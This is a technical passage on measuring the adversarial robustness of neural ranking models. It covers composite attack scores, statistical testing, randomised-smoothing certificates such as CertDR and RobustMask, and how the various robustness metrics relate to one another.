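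### A single score for nine attacks

The empirical robustness score from *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* averages the results of nine attacks. The model represents each image as a vector of length 1 and ranks candidates by their distance from the query. After each attack, the tester measures a quantity z and converts it to a score between 0 and 100, where higher means more robust.

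| Attack | Quantity z after the attack | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Promote an item by editing it | its rank, as a percentage of the list | 2z |
| Demote an item by editing it | its rank, as a percentage of the list | 100 − z |
| Promote an item by editing the query | its rank, as a percentage of the list | 2z |
| Demote an item by editing the query | its rank, as a percentage of the list | 100 − z |
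| Make the query resemble a random image | cosine similarity of the two vectors | 100(1 − z) |
| Move the query's vector as far as possible | distance moved | 100(1 − z/2) |
| The same attack, measured a second way | Recall@1 | z |
| Pull wrong images closer and push correct ones away | Recall@1 | z |
| Pull the query towards the nearest wrong image | Recall@1 | z |
| Push the original first result out of the top four | percentage of first results that stay | z |

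The scaling depends on where the items start. For promotion, the tester picks items at random, so they start halfway down the list on average. An attack with no effect leaves z at about 50, so the model scores 100 points. For demotion, the items start in the top 1%.

The attack that moves the query's vector counts twice, so nine attacks give ten numbers. The double counting favours defences that train against that attack, including one called EST. On MNIST, EST scores 40.5 overall, but its numbers for the other eight attacks average 31.9.

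The table lists clean Recall@1 followed by the robustness score. EST trains the model on images that an attack has altered to move their vectors as far as possible. Revised EST does the same but leaves the query image unattacked. ACT uses an attack to pull relevant and irrelevant images together, then trains the model to separate them.

| Dataset | No defence | EST | Revised EST | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
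| MNIST, handwritten digits | 99.0 / 13.3 | 98.3 / 40.5 | 98.8 / 71.9 | 98.6 / 78.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 87.6 / 4.5 | 78.6 / 36.4 | 79.8 / 56.9 | 79.4 / 67.7 |
| CUB, birds | 53.9 / 3.8 | 8.5 / 5.3 | 13.6 / 26.6 | 27.5 / 33.9 |
| CARS, cars | 62.5 / 3.6 | 30.7 / 7.3 | 31.9 / 26.1 | 43.4 / 38.6 |
| SOP, online products | 62.9 / 4.0 | 46.0 / 31.7 | 47.2 / 47.2 | 47.5 / 50.8 |

ACT has the highest robustness score on all five datasets. Compared with the undefended model on the bird photographs, its score is about nine times as high, but it finds a correct image only half as often without an attack.

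Scores from different datasets aren't comparable, partly because the attacks could change each pixel by up to 77/255 on the first two datasets but only 8/255 on the others. Clean accuracy also affects the score, because three of the ten numbers are Recall@1 under attack, which should not exceed clean Recall@1. If clean Recall@1 is 27.5, even a model that no attack could affect would score only about 78.

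A poor ranking model can score higher for robustness than a better one. One EST model for bird photographs scored 20.6 for robustness with a clean Recall@1 of only 6.3, while an ACT model trained with the same sampling method scored 12.6 with a clean Recall@1 of 18.5. One attack moved the EST model's query vectors by only 0.013, so the model received 99 points for that attack, nearly half of its total. But after another attack, its query vectors had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with those of random images. The model had probably given all images nearly the same vector, which left little room for an attack to move them.

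The average can also be high when a model almost always fails against one type of attack. ACT scores 78.6 on MNIST, but when the attacker tried to push the original first result out of the top four, that result stayed in the top four only 1.1% of the time.

### Does resistance to simple attacks carry over to harder ones?

The robustness score covers only attacks that use full knowledge of the model. The researchers left out black-box attacks, which don't use the model's internals, and attacks that must work on several models or images at once. They argued that the image edits these attacks need are harder to find, so a model that resists the simpler attacks in the score will probably resist these too. They didn't test this on their defended models and listed black-box attacks on strong defences as future work.

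The argument holds for a perfect search, because an attacker with full knowledge can always ignore it. The best attack with that knowledge is therefore at least as strong as the best one without it, given the same goal and limits. But real searches are imperfect. These attacks took 32 steps following the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the score. A defence can make the gradients uninformative while the harmful edits still work, a problem called gradient masking.

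A badly chosen attack goal can also overstate a model's robustness. Kira and colleagues point out that one common goal has a gradient of zero whenever the model ranks the correct image first by a comfortable margin, so an attack using it would leave those rankings unchanged. They chose a goal without this flaw, measured success on the full ranking and tried stronger search methods, and found no sign of gradient masking.

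The text results show that the argument does not hold as a general rule. On the reranker trained against gradient-guided swaps, those swaps succeeded 88.3% of the time and took 178 steps on average. Language-model swaps, which need only the reranker's scores, succeeded 91.4% of the time and took 111 steps on average. The attack that used less knowledge of the reranker was therefore stronger here, although it had been weaker on the undefended reranker.

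Some evidence suggests that robustness can carry over between similar image attacks. *ARIA* (2022) trained an image-retrieval model to withstand changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. Its recall under such attacks was 85.1%, compared with 0.0% for the main baseline, and it also resisted other types of small pixel change. Inserting a sentence into a passage and swapping its tokens are much less alike than these image attacks, which may be why protection carried over so poorly between the two in the text study.

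Testers should also let the attacker adapt to the defence. Qian found that adding a reranker reduced the attack's success, but adapting the attack to the reranker then brought a 6.2% increase in the share of target queries with the inserted document in the top ten. This gain is modest, but it came from one attempt at adaptation, and another attacker might do better.

### Mean, worst case or each attack separately?

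Suppose we test two defended models on the same 100 queries with three attacks. Model P still gives a correct first result for 70, 70 and 10 queries under the three attacks, and model Q for 45 under each. P has the higher mean (50 versus 45), but Q has the better worst case (45 versus 10).

The mean also depends on which attacks the tester includes. If we add two near-copies of the attack that hurts P most, P's mean falls to 34 while Q's stays at 45, even though neither model has changed. A mean is most useful when its weights reflect how often each attack occurs in practice, but testers rarely know those frequencies.

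Even the lowest of the three scores can overstate Q's robustness, because an attacker can try all three attacks on each query and keep whichever works. Q is then correct only on queries where every attack fails. There could be 45 of these if the attacks all break the same queries, or none if they break different ones. Calculating this number requires results for individual queries, which published averages don't provide.

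The choice matters for the real rerankers too. The table below uses the success rates reported earlier, so lower is better.

| Reranker training | Mean of the three edit and swap attacks | Highest of those three | Mean of all five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | 87.2% | 95.2% | 57.5% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 88.3% | 91.4% | 57.9% |
| Combined | 89.2% | 94.5% | 53.6% |

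A different method scores best in each column. Combined training has the worst mean over the edit and swap attacks, but the best mean when the two injection attacks are included. Some of the gaps are only a point or two and may be due to chance. Reporting every attack separately takes more space but lets readers calculate whichever summary they need.

### How many queries, and which targets?

For the edit and swap attacks, Tamber and colleagues sampled three irrelevant passages per query. Their reported percentages are consistent with 291 passages, or 97 queries. If the passages were independent, a success rate of 78.0% would have a 95% margin of error of about 4.8 percentage points. But passages for the same query are ranked against the same leading results, so attacks on them tend to succeed or fail together. If all three always had the same outcome, the margin would be 8.2 points.

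The choice of passage also affects the score. In one of the study's examples, the attack needed 40 gradient-guided swaps to move a passage about trees to first place for a query about caffeine on a dense retriever. The average for the undefended retriever in the main test was 16.2. This is a single case, and the attack could change only the second half of the text, but it suggests that testing with off-topic passages would make a model look more robust.

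When two models face attacks on the same passages, a paired test is more sensitive than comparing two separate margins of error. It uses only the passages on which the outcomes differ. For example, gradient-guided swaps succeeded on 285 of 291 passages with the undefended reranker and on all 291 with the one trained on injected text. All six differences point the same way, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time, counting both directions. But if the six passages belonged to only two queries, the evidence would amount to two independent observations, which would agree by chance 50% of the time.

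Treating the query as the unit is therefore safer. Tamber and colleagues did this when they tested whether stronger training made models more robust. They combined the results for each query before calculating 70 correlations, some of them for models that score chatbot answers. At the usual 5% level, three or four of these would look significant by chance even if training did nothing, so they corrected for the number of tests. However, they tested only for improvements, so their results can't establish whether a defence made another weakness worse.

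The bootstrap is another way to estimate sampling error, and Qian used it with 1,000 resamples. The program draws queries at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has a set of the original size, then recalculates the score. The spread of the scores across resamples gives a margin of error. To compare two attacks or two models, the program uses the same resampled queries for both.

One of Qian's test sets has 3,452 queries, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The gap between PoisonedRAG's success rates of 97% and 48.2% is far larger, so a score with a small margin of error can still change a lot when the test's rules change.

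Resampling queries also keeps the trained model fixed. Training the same defence again from a different random start could change its robustness, and only repeated training can measure by how much. To check this, Kira and colleagues trained ARAFT a second time on one of their two models.

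## What can be guaranteed against every permitted change?

A certificate proves that one ranked list withstands every permitted change, which no attack test can prove. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, applied such proofs to neural text ranking with a method called CertDR. The attacker may replace any number of words with synonyms from a fixed list, in any document ranked below position K. If the ranked list is certified, none of these documents can enter the top K.

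Suppose all the edits in the ten-document example were permitted. A certificate for K = 5 would rule out the result in system X, where d10 reaches first place. It would allow the results in Y and Z, where the edited documents rise but stay below fifth place. Z could not have a valid certificate for K = 6, because d10 climbs to sixth.

The proof also covers an attacker who edits all the lower documents at once. With a pointwise ranker, the top K documents keep their scores and their order, so nDCG@K stays the same. The proof would not apply to a listwise ranker.

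### Why not check every edit?

The average passage in MS MARCO has 58 words. If each word has two synonyms, the attacker has three choices per word, which gives 3⁵⁸ or about 4.7 × 10²⁷ versions of the passage. A computer that scored a million versions per second would need about 150 trillion years to score them all. Even if the attacker had to change exactly five words, there would be about 147 million versions to check for each of the 90 documents below tenth place in a list of 100.

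### A bound from random copies

Randomised smoothing avoids this search by replacing the ranker with one that is easier to analyse. CertDR adapts the idea from *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), which uses it for text classification.

The defender first gives every word w a perturbation set T_w, which holds its closest synonyms. To make a random copy R of a document, the program replaces each word with a random member of its set. The smoothed score is the average score over all possible copies, where the original ranker f gives scores between 0 and 1:

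$$\bar f(q,d) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\,[f(q,R)]$$

If the attacker swaps w for a synonym w′, the program draws from T_w′ instead of T_w. The two sets usually have many words in common. Let o_w be the smallest overlap that any permitted synonym can produce:

$$o_w = \min_{w'} \frac{|T_w \cap T_{w'}|}{|T_w|}$$

The proof assumes that a word and its synonyms have perturbation sets of the same size. Even if the attacker changes every word, a random copy of the original document is then also a possible copy of the edited one with a probability of at least the product of all the o_w. The ranker gives these shared copies the same scores as before. On the remaining copies the edit can raise the score by at most 1, so

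$$\bar f(q,d') \le \bar f(q,d) + o_d, \qquad o_d = 1 - \prod_{w \in d} o_w$$

To enter the top K, an edited document has to outscore d_K, the document in position K, whose text stays the same. CertDR therefore certifies the list if

$$\Delta_L = \bar f(q,d_K) - \bar f(q,d_{K+1}) - \max_{d \text{ below } K} o_d > 0$$

In a classifier, one edit can lower the right label's score and raise a wrong label's score, so Ye and colleagues subtract the bound twice. A ranking certificate would need a similar second term if the attacker could also edit documents in the top K.

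The bound weakens quickly as the text gets longer. If every word has an overlap of 0.999, o_d is 0.06 for a passage of 58 words but 0.68 for a document of 1,129 words, the average length in MS MARCO's document collection. Larger perturbation sets can increase the overlap, but they also make the copies less like the original. When Ye and colleagues raised the maximum set size from 100 words to 1,000 in a test on film reviews, clean accuracy fell from 88.1% to 67.5% and certified accuracy from 81.2% to 65.1%.

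### One certificate, step by step

In the ten-document example, suppose K = 5 and the scores are invented. Some words have an overlap of 0.9 and the rest have an overlap of 1. A document with two of the 0.9 words has o_d = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

| Document | Smoothed score | Words with overlap 0.9 | Largest possible rise | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d5 | 0.72 | not edited | – | 0.72 |
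| d6 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.190 | 0.540 |
| d7 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| d8 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.220 |
| d9 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.271 | 0.421 |
| d10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.190 | 0.240 |

The gap between d5 and d6 is 0.37, and the largest possible rise is 0.271, so the margin is 0.099. If these scores were exact, that margin would be enough to certify the list.

CertDR's test is stricter than necessary because it combines the score of d6 with the largest rise of any document. Suppose d10 had five weaker words instead of two. Its largest rise would be 0.41 and the margin would be −0.04, so CertDR would not certify the list, even though d10 could reach only 0.46, well below d5. Checking each document's highest possible score would certify the list, but it would require estimating the scores of all the lower documents instead of just one.

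### How certain is the guarantee?

The bound itself is deterministic, but the smoothed scores have to be estimated, since averaging over every copy would take as long as checking every edit. CertDR uses 1,000 random copies and asks for 95% confidence, which adds an allowance for sampling error of 0.086. This matches a formula from Ye and colleagues,

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta) + \ln m}{2n}}$$

with n = 1,000 copies, m = 2 scores and an error probability δ of 0.05. In the worked example, the margin of 0.099 shrinks to 0.013, which is still enough. Halving the allowance would take four times as many copies.

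The 95% confidence applies to each list separately, so a test with 200 queries could produce up to ten false certificates on average, although the formula is conservative and the real number is probably much lower. For 95% confidence in all 200 decisions together, the allowance would have to rise to 0.134. The certificate also describes the exact average over all copies, so a live ranker that averages a small sample could still let an edited document in by chance.

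Some certificates need no sampling. Interval bound propagation, an older method for classifiers, gives a deterministic proof by calculating the range of possible outputs layer by layer. But Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, note that the method's loose bounds make it hard to use with models as large as BERT.

### The certified robust query percentage in 2022

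The certified robust query percentage, or CRQ, is the share of queries whose lists pass the test:

$$\text{CRQ} = \frac{\text{queries with a certified list}}{\text{all test queries}}$$

Wu and colleagues measured it on 200 queries from each of two MS MARCO collections, with 100 candidates per query. They applied CertDR to BM25, Duet and BERT.

| Ranker and collection | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 50 |
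|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, documents | 3.0% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| BM25, passages | 12.5% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Duet, documents | 9.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Duet, passages | 7.0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERT, documents | 15.5% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERT, passages | 14.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 9.5% | 3.0% | 0% |

A certificate for one K does not carry over to another, because each depends on the gap between a different pair of neighbouring documents. For BERT on passages, the certification rate doubles from K = 4 to K = 5. In some lists, apparently, the fifth document could overtake the fourth, but no lower document could overtake the fifth.

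The method itself partly causes the low rates at large K. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the 99 gaps between consecutive scores in a list of 100 add up to at most 1. Each certificate needs a gap above 0.086, so no list can have certificates at more than 11 of the 99 cut-offs, even if its ranker is immune to attack. BM25's positive rate at high K is 0.5%, or a single query, which is weak evidence for Wu and colleagues' suggestion that BM25 is more robust than neural models.

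Comparisons between models also depend on how each one turns its raw outputs into scores between 0 and 1. With the usual sigmoid function, raw outputs of 1 and −1 become 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 0.46. Multiplying the raw outputs by three leaves the original ranking unchanged but widens the gap to 0.91, so a model may look more certifiable just because its scores are more extreme.

### Why conditional success rates stand apart

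Wu and colleagues also attacked the certified lists with PRADA. Their conditional success rate, or CondSR, is the average share of edited documents that rise, counting only queries with a certified list:

$$\text{CondSR} = \frac{\sum_{q \text{ certified}} \text{share of edited documents that rise for } q}{\text{number of certified queries}}$$

For BERT, the success rate was 40.0% on documents with K = 10 and 57.4% on passages with K = 5. These rates don't contradict the certificates, since a document that climbs from position 80 to 40 counts as a success even though it stays outside the top K. If success meant entering the top K, a valid certificate would guarantee a rate of zero for every permitted attack.

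An ordinary attack success rate covers all queries, while CondSR leaves out every list the method couldn't certify. For BERT on documents at K = 10, the CRQ was 3.0%, so the CondSR of 40.0% seems to be based on only six of the 200 lists. If each query has the same number of edited documents, the success rate over all 200 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 98.2%. The paper still compares CondSR with the ordinary success rates of other defences. A fair comparison would measure the attack success rate against every defence on the same queries, and could then report results for the certified lists separately.

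### Hiding words instead of swapping them

CertDR's defender has to know the attacker's synonym list. In *RobustMask*, published in December 2025, Liu and colleagues drop this requirement and let the attacker replace up to R words with anything, including misspellings. Their ranker makes copies of a document, hides a randomly chosen share of the words in each, and averages the copies' scores. A copy that hides every changed word is identical to a copy of the original document with the same words hidden.

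For a document of T words with k left visible, the chance that at least one changed word remains visible is

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{T-R}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}$$

An edit can raise the smoothed score by at most Δ, because only these copies differ and each score can rise by at most 1. The certified radius is the largest R for which the guarantee holds, which makes it a lower limit on the smallest harmful change that Goren and colleagues used to define robustness. Mean certified robustness (MCR) averages the radius over queries, and the mean certified robustness radius (MCRR) first divides it by the document's length:

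$$\text{MCR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q} R_q, \qquad \text{MCRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q} \frac{R_q}{T_q}$$

If two lists can each withstand three changed words, in documents of 60 and 20 words, the MCR is 3 and the MCRR is 10%. Neither measure shows how the certificates vary between lists. The MCR would also be 3 if one list could withstand six changed words and the other none.

The researchers tested a BERT-based ranker on MS MARCO passages and TREC 2019 queries, with K set to 1, 3, 5 and 10. They report a CRQ of 58% for the top ten, and claim certificates for over 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of the text. Hiding more words lowered the CRQ but increased the certified radius. The CRQ therefore needs a stated minimum radius, since a list that withstands only one changed word gives much less protection than one that withstands 15.

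### Does the RobustMask proof hold?

The published bound seems to contain an error. The paper uses αβΔ instead of Δ. Here α is the chance of drawing one particular set of visible words, and β is the average score of the attacked text after masking. The proof appears to count α twice.

The published bound fails for a two-word document in which one word is hidden at random and the attacker replaces one of the two. Suppose the ranker gives a score of 1 when the new word is visible and 0 otherwise. The smoothed score then rises from 0 to 1/2, but the bound allows a rise of at most 1/4. Zeng and colleagues' corresponding bound for classifiers is βΔ, without the extra factor.

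For a 58-word passage with 30% of its words hidden, α is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The published formula would then certify almost any list against any number of changed words. The reported rates are much lower, so the experiments may have used a different calculation.

The factor β causes another problem because a defender in ranking has to limit how far a document's score can rise, whereas a defender in classification has to limit how far the right label's score can fall. This makes β depend on words that the attacker hasn't chosen yet, rather than on how the model treats the original text. RobustMask estimates β by sampling positions in the original document, which can't measure how the ranker would score the attacker's words. The safe choice is β = 1, which Levine and Feizi used in an earlier certificate for images. The table shows the score gap needed for a 58-word passage with β = 1, before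 any allowance for sampling error.

| Words hidden | 1 word changed | 5 words changed | 17 words changed (about 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.707 | 0.999 | almost 1 |
| 60% | 0.397 | 0.929 | almost 1 |
| 90% | 0.103 | 0.433 | 0.889 |

Certifying changes to 30% of a typical passage would therefore require a very large gap between neighbouring documents, even with 90% of the words hidden. The paper also gives no confidence level for its sampled estimates. It seems safer to treat the 58% figure and the certified radii as provisional until somebody corrects the proof and repeats the calculation.

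Even with a sound proof, the 58% would not be directly comparable with CertDR's 9.5% for BERT on passages. CertDR allows every word to change, but only to a listed synonym, while RobustMask allows any replacement for a limited number of words. The paper also claims to cut PRADA's success rate from 57.4% to 16.7%. The first figure matches CertDR's conditional rate on certified lists, and the second does not appear in any of the paper's tables of attack results.

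### Clean accuracy and computing cost

Smoothing can substantially reduce accuracy on unaltered documents. CertDR lowered BERT's MRR@10 on MS MARCO documents from 0.443 to 0.364, a relative drop of 18%. When the model was not trained on randomly altered documents, the score fell to 0.226.

In the RobustMask experiments on MS MARCO passages, the ranker's MRR@10 was 0.343 without smoothing and 0.319 with CertDR. With RobustMask, it was 0.340 when 30% of the words were hidden and 0.341 when 60% were. BERT may cope better with hidden words because it learned to fill in missing words during pre-training. The drops quoted earlier, 1% to 2% for RobustMask and 3% to 5% for CertDR, appear to be percentage points below a plain BERT ranker. As shares of that ranker's score, they are about 3% for RobustMask and 9% to 11% for CertDR.

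Both methods also require many more model calls. With 50 masked copies of each document, scoring 100 candidates takes 5,000 calls instead of 100. Liu and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 200 copies and found little difference in clean MRR@10, though certification needs many more copies. They describe the overhead as low because the model is small and the copies can run in parallel, but they ran this comparison only on the TREC queries because testing on MS MARCO would have taken too long. Neither paper gives run times.

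### What a certified rate leaves out

A list without a certificate may still be robust. Ye and colleagues proved that their bound can't be improved using the smoothed scores alone, because some model with the same scores would reach it, but the model in use may be far less vulnerable. If the proof and its assumptions hold, the certified rate is a lower limit on the share of robust lists, apart from sampling error. A successful permitted attack proves that a list isn't robust, so the share of lists that no such attack has broken is an upper limit.

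The guarantee covers only the permitted changes. CertDR's certificates don't cover typos, inserted sentences, edited queries or synonyms missing from the list. RobustMask counts changes position by position. Adding one word at the start of a document and cutting one from the end shifts every other word by one place, so nearly every position may count as changed. In their attack tests, Liu and colleagues inserted text in this way and described the changes as at most 5% of the content. With 60% of the words hidden, the success rate of keyword stuffing against BERT fell from 92.9% to 33.3%. (The table calls these defence success rates, but the text treats them as attack success rates.) This is useful evidence about one attack, but a certificate for changes to 5% of the positions wouldn't cover that attack.

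Neither certificate covers edits to documents already in the top K. A seller in fifth place could still edit a page to reach first, and someone who can tamper with a competitor's page could push it out of the top K. Wu and colleagues leave a guarantee for the order of the top K to future work.

A certified list can still be bad. Lists from the useless file-name ranker described earlier could be certified, because every random copy of a document would get the same score. Certified accuracy for classifiers avoids this problem by counting an input only if its label is both correct and provably stable. A ranking version could count only certified lists with a relevant document in the top K. If 15% of lists are certified and 60% have a relevant document in the top K, the share with both could be anywhere from 0% to 15%.

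## What does one metric imply about another?

The metrics disagree even about the three short lists in the ten-document example. The last column names the most robust system by each measure.

| Measure after the attack | System X | System Y | System Z | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rise | 33% | 100% | 67% | X |
| Average places gained | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Y |
| Entry into the top 3 | 33% | 0% | 0% | Y and Z |
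| Mean help-defeat rate | 33% | 0% | 0% | Y and Z |
| Reciprocal rank (clean: 0.500) | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Y and Z |
| Recall@5 (clean: 1.000) | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Y and Z |
| nDCG@5 (clean: 0.624) | 0.307 | 0.624 | 0.624 | Y and Z |
| nDCG@10 (clean: 0.624) | 0.525 | 0.624 | 0.624 | Y and Z |
| Top change | 1 | 0 | 0 | Y and Z |
| Jaccard@7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | X and Y |
| Kendall's tau | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.60 | Y |
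| RBO, p = 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.97 | Y |
| Could have a certificate for K = 5 | no | yes | yes | Y and Z |

System X is the most robust by the any-rise rate but the least robust by every accuracy measure. Kendall's tau ranks Y first and gives X and Z the same score, although only X loses accuracy. Even so, the metrics are not independent, because some combinations of scores can't occur.

### What must hold for a pointwise ranker

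The results in this section are our own derivations from the metrics' definitions, not findings from the literature. They assume a pointwise ranker, a fixed query and candidate list, no tied scores, and an attacker who edits only irrelevant documents.

If the order stays exactly the same, no edited document has risen and every relevant document is where it was, so the any-rise rate is zero and clean and robust accuracy are equal. Neither result implies that the order stayed the same. If an edit backfires and d8 drops to tenth place, the any-rise rate is zero but the order has changed. Systems Y and Z show that accuracy can also stay the same while the order changes.

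If no edited document rises, no unedited document falls. Suppose an unedited document did fall from position r. Then the first r positions would hold r other documents. The unedited ones among them were already above it, because unedited documents keep their relative order. The edited ones haven't risen, so they were above it too. But only r − 1 documents were above it before the attack, which is a contradiction.

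Accuracy therefore can't drop unless at least one edited document rises. If a tester edits nine documents per query and accuracy drops on 45% of queries, the any-rise rate must be at least 5%. But edited documents can rise without lowering accuracy. In system Y, every edited document rises and accuracy stays the same.

The number of edits also limits the damage. Only edited documents can overtake a relevant one, so m edits can push it from position r to r + m at most. If the first relevant document stands at r, then

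$$\text{loss in reciprocal rank} \le \frac{1}{r} - \frac{1}{r+m}$$

Editing one other document can lower the reciprocal rank of a relevant document in first place by 0.5, and editing nine can lower it by 0.9. If the relevant document is in tenth place, editing nine others can lower its reciprocal rank by only 0.047. The relative drop is at most m/(r + m), where r is the relevant document's original rank and m is the number of edited documents, so one edited document per query can at most halve the MRR of a pointwise ranker. This bound applies to MRR over the full list, not to MRR with a cut-off. A small drop in MRR doesn't show that the attacker made few edits, since 99 failed edits would leave MRR unchanged.

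The same argument gives a lower limit for Kendall's tau. With nine edited documents in a list of 100, at most 855 of the 4,950 pairs can change order, so tau can't fall below 0.65. A tau of 0.70 would be close to the worst possible result in that test, even though it may look like moderate agreement.

A top-K certificate against edits outside the top K guarantees that those edits cannot change any metric that depends only on the first K positions, such as nDCG@K, MRR@K, top change and Jaccard@K. If the first relevant document is in the top K, they also cannot change the reciprocal rank over the full list. The any-rise rate can still be 100%, as it is for system Y, which is compatible with a certificate for K = 5.

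Stable accuracy doesn't imply that a certificate exists. If an edit raises d10 to fourth place in the original list, d4 drops out of the top four. Both documents are irrelevant, so every accuracy measure at K = 4 stays the same even though d10 has entered the top four.

### How much accuracy can a changed list cost?

Measures of rank consistency can't give the loss of accuracy, but they could still put an upper limit on it. Tau is poor at this, since it can be 0.96 even when the first of 100 results falls to last place.

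*Exact Risk Certificates for Pairwise-Judged Reranking* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a much better limit. Its formula calculates how much nDCG a search team could lose by replacing one ranking with another when it doesn't know which documents are relevant. An attack also replaces one ranking with another, so the formula applies here too. It belongs to an older family of measures called maximised effectiveness difference, which are based on the relevance labels that make two rankings' scores differ most.

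Each position up to K has the usual nDCG weight, 1/log₂(position + 1), and later positions have weight 0. For each document, subtract the weight of its new position from the weight of its old one. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the positive differences, largest first, with zeros after them. The largest possible loss is

$$\max_{1 \le m \le K} \frac{s_1 + \dots + s_m}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} 1/\log_2(j+1)}$$

The numerator is the DCG lost when the relevant documents are the m that lost the most, and the denominator is the best possible DCG for m relevant documents. Wang and colleagues prove that graded labels can't make the loss larger. In system Z with K = 10, d6 loses 0.055 and d7 loses 0.044. If only d6 were relevant, nDCG@10 would fall by 0.055. If both were relevant, it would fall by the maximum, 0.099/1.631, or 0.061.

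| System | Actual loss, nDCG@5 | Largest possible loss, nDCG@5 | Actual loss, nDCG@10 | Largest possible loss, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.317 | 0.463 | 0.099 | 0.369 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.044 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.061 |

Unlike tau, the limit distinguishes X from Z. It also holds when labels are missing, because no relabelling of the documents could make the attack on Z cause a loss of more than 0.061.

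For a pointwise ranker, the formula also covers untried attacks. A single promoted document does the most damage when it jumps from below tenth place to first. This lowers nDCG@10 by at most 0.404, and the drop is largest when the relevant documents are those previously in first and tenth place.

Wang and colleagues also lower the limit by asking a language model which of two documents is more relevant. In their example, a document falls from second to fourth place, and the limit drops from 0.20 to 0.04 once the model rates the document now in second place as at least as relevant. This helps little against spam, because the limit doesn't change when the model correctly rates the promoted document below the ones it passed.

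### When do these implications fail?

The proofs for pointwise rankers assume that unedited documents keep their relative order, which listwise and setwise rankers don't guarantee. The proofs also fail if the attacker edits relevant documents.

| Implication | Listwise or setwise ranker | Attacker edits relevant documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged order: no rise, equal accuracy | holds | holds |
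| No edited document rises: accuracy can't drop | fails | fails |
| m edits: a relevant document falls at most m places | fails | fails for an edited relevant document |
| No document enters the top K: same Recall@K and Precision@K | holds | holds if all edits are below position K |
| No document enters the top K: same MRR@K and nDCG@K | fails | holds if all edits are below position K |

Suppose d10 is edited but stays in last place, and its new text makes a listwise ranker swap d2, the highest-ranked relevant document, with d3. The reciprocal rank falls from 1/2 to 1/3 even though the edited document has not risen. If the text instead moves d2 to ninth place, a single edit has lowered a relevant document by seven places.

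Some pairwise rankers can do this too, such as those that order documents by number of wins. Say A has six wins and B has five. Two edited documents that used to lose to both now beat A but still lose to B. A then has four wins and falls below B, although the comparison between A and B has not changed.

How much one document's text affects the judgement of another has to be measured. In *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) had a setwise reranker judge the same relevant document 30 times per query, in batches of ten. The variance of its yes-or-no answers was 0.062 with the batch and its order fixed, 0.103 with the order shuffled, and 0.113 with the other nine documents also replaced, so most of the added variation came from the order. But the replacements were ordinary search results, and text designed by an attacker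 to influence the model could have a much larger effect.

The variance of 0.062 also means the reranker can give different answers to identical input, so an attack that changes nothing could appear to succeed or fail by chance. Testers should rank the unattacked list at least twice and measure how much the ranking changes.

An edit can also affect reranking by moving a document up in the first-stage results, which changes the order in which the reranker receives the candidates. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) describes how this order can change a model's preference between two candidates. Removing the model's sensitivity to order wouldn't fully solve the problem, because one candidate's text could still affect another's score.

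Two rankers with equal accuracy may also differ greatly in stability. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) trained one language model in five ways to score 20 candidates per prompt. The five versions were within 0.010 of each other in nDCG@10, averaged over 18 collections. The paper then shuffled the candidates and recorded which documents scored above a fixed threshold. The average Jaccard overlap of these sets between two shuffles ranged from 0.66 for the least stable version to 0.84 for the most stable. Because the shuffles were random, this overlap measures ordinary instability, not resistance to an attacker.

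If a system sends only documents that score above a threshold to the next stage, its results can also change when the order doesn't. For example, if every score falls by 0.1, the order and every metric based on positions stay the same, but fewer documents pass the threshold.

Even for a pointwise ranker, the any-rise rate doesn't show whether reciprocal rank has fallen if the attacker can edit relevant documents. If an edit drops d2 to last place, no edited document has risen, so the any-rise rate is 0%. The reciprocal rank still falls from 1/2 to 1/4, because the first relevant document is now d5, in fourth place. If an edit instead moves d5 to first place, the any-rise rate is 100% and the reciprocal rank doubles to 1.

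Published tests may contain a few such cases. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* excludes relevant passages from its training edits but doesn't mention excluding them from its test edits. For its undefended BERT ranker, clean MRR@100 is 0.0092 higher than clean MRR@10. This difference comes from queries whose first relevant passage ranks 11th to 100th. Each such query adds at most 1/11 to the sum being averaged, so they must make up at least 10% of queries. The test edits one in ten of the passages at these positions. Unless the researchers excluded relevant passages, the test probably edited one for about 1% of queries or more, which is too few to matter much.

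### Natural error and boundary error

The same 2023 paper proposes a more general link between accuracy and robustness. It adapts a result about classifiers by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. A classifier's natural error is the share of clean inputs it gets wrong. Its boundary error is the share it gets right but that some permitted change would make it get wrong. Its robust error is 1 minus its robust accuracy, and

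$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

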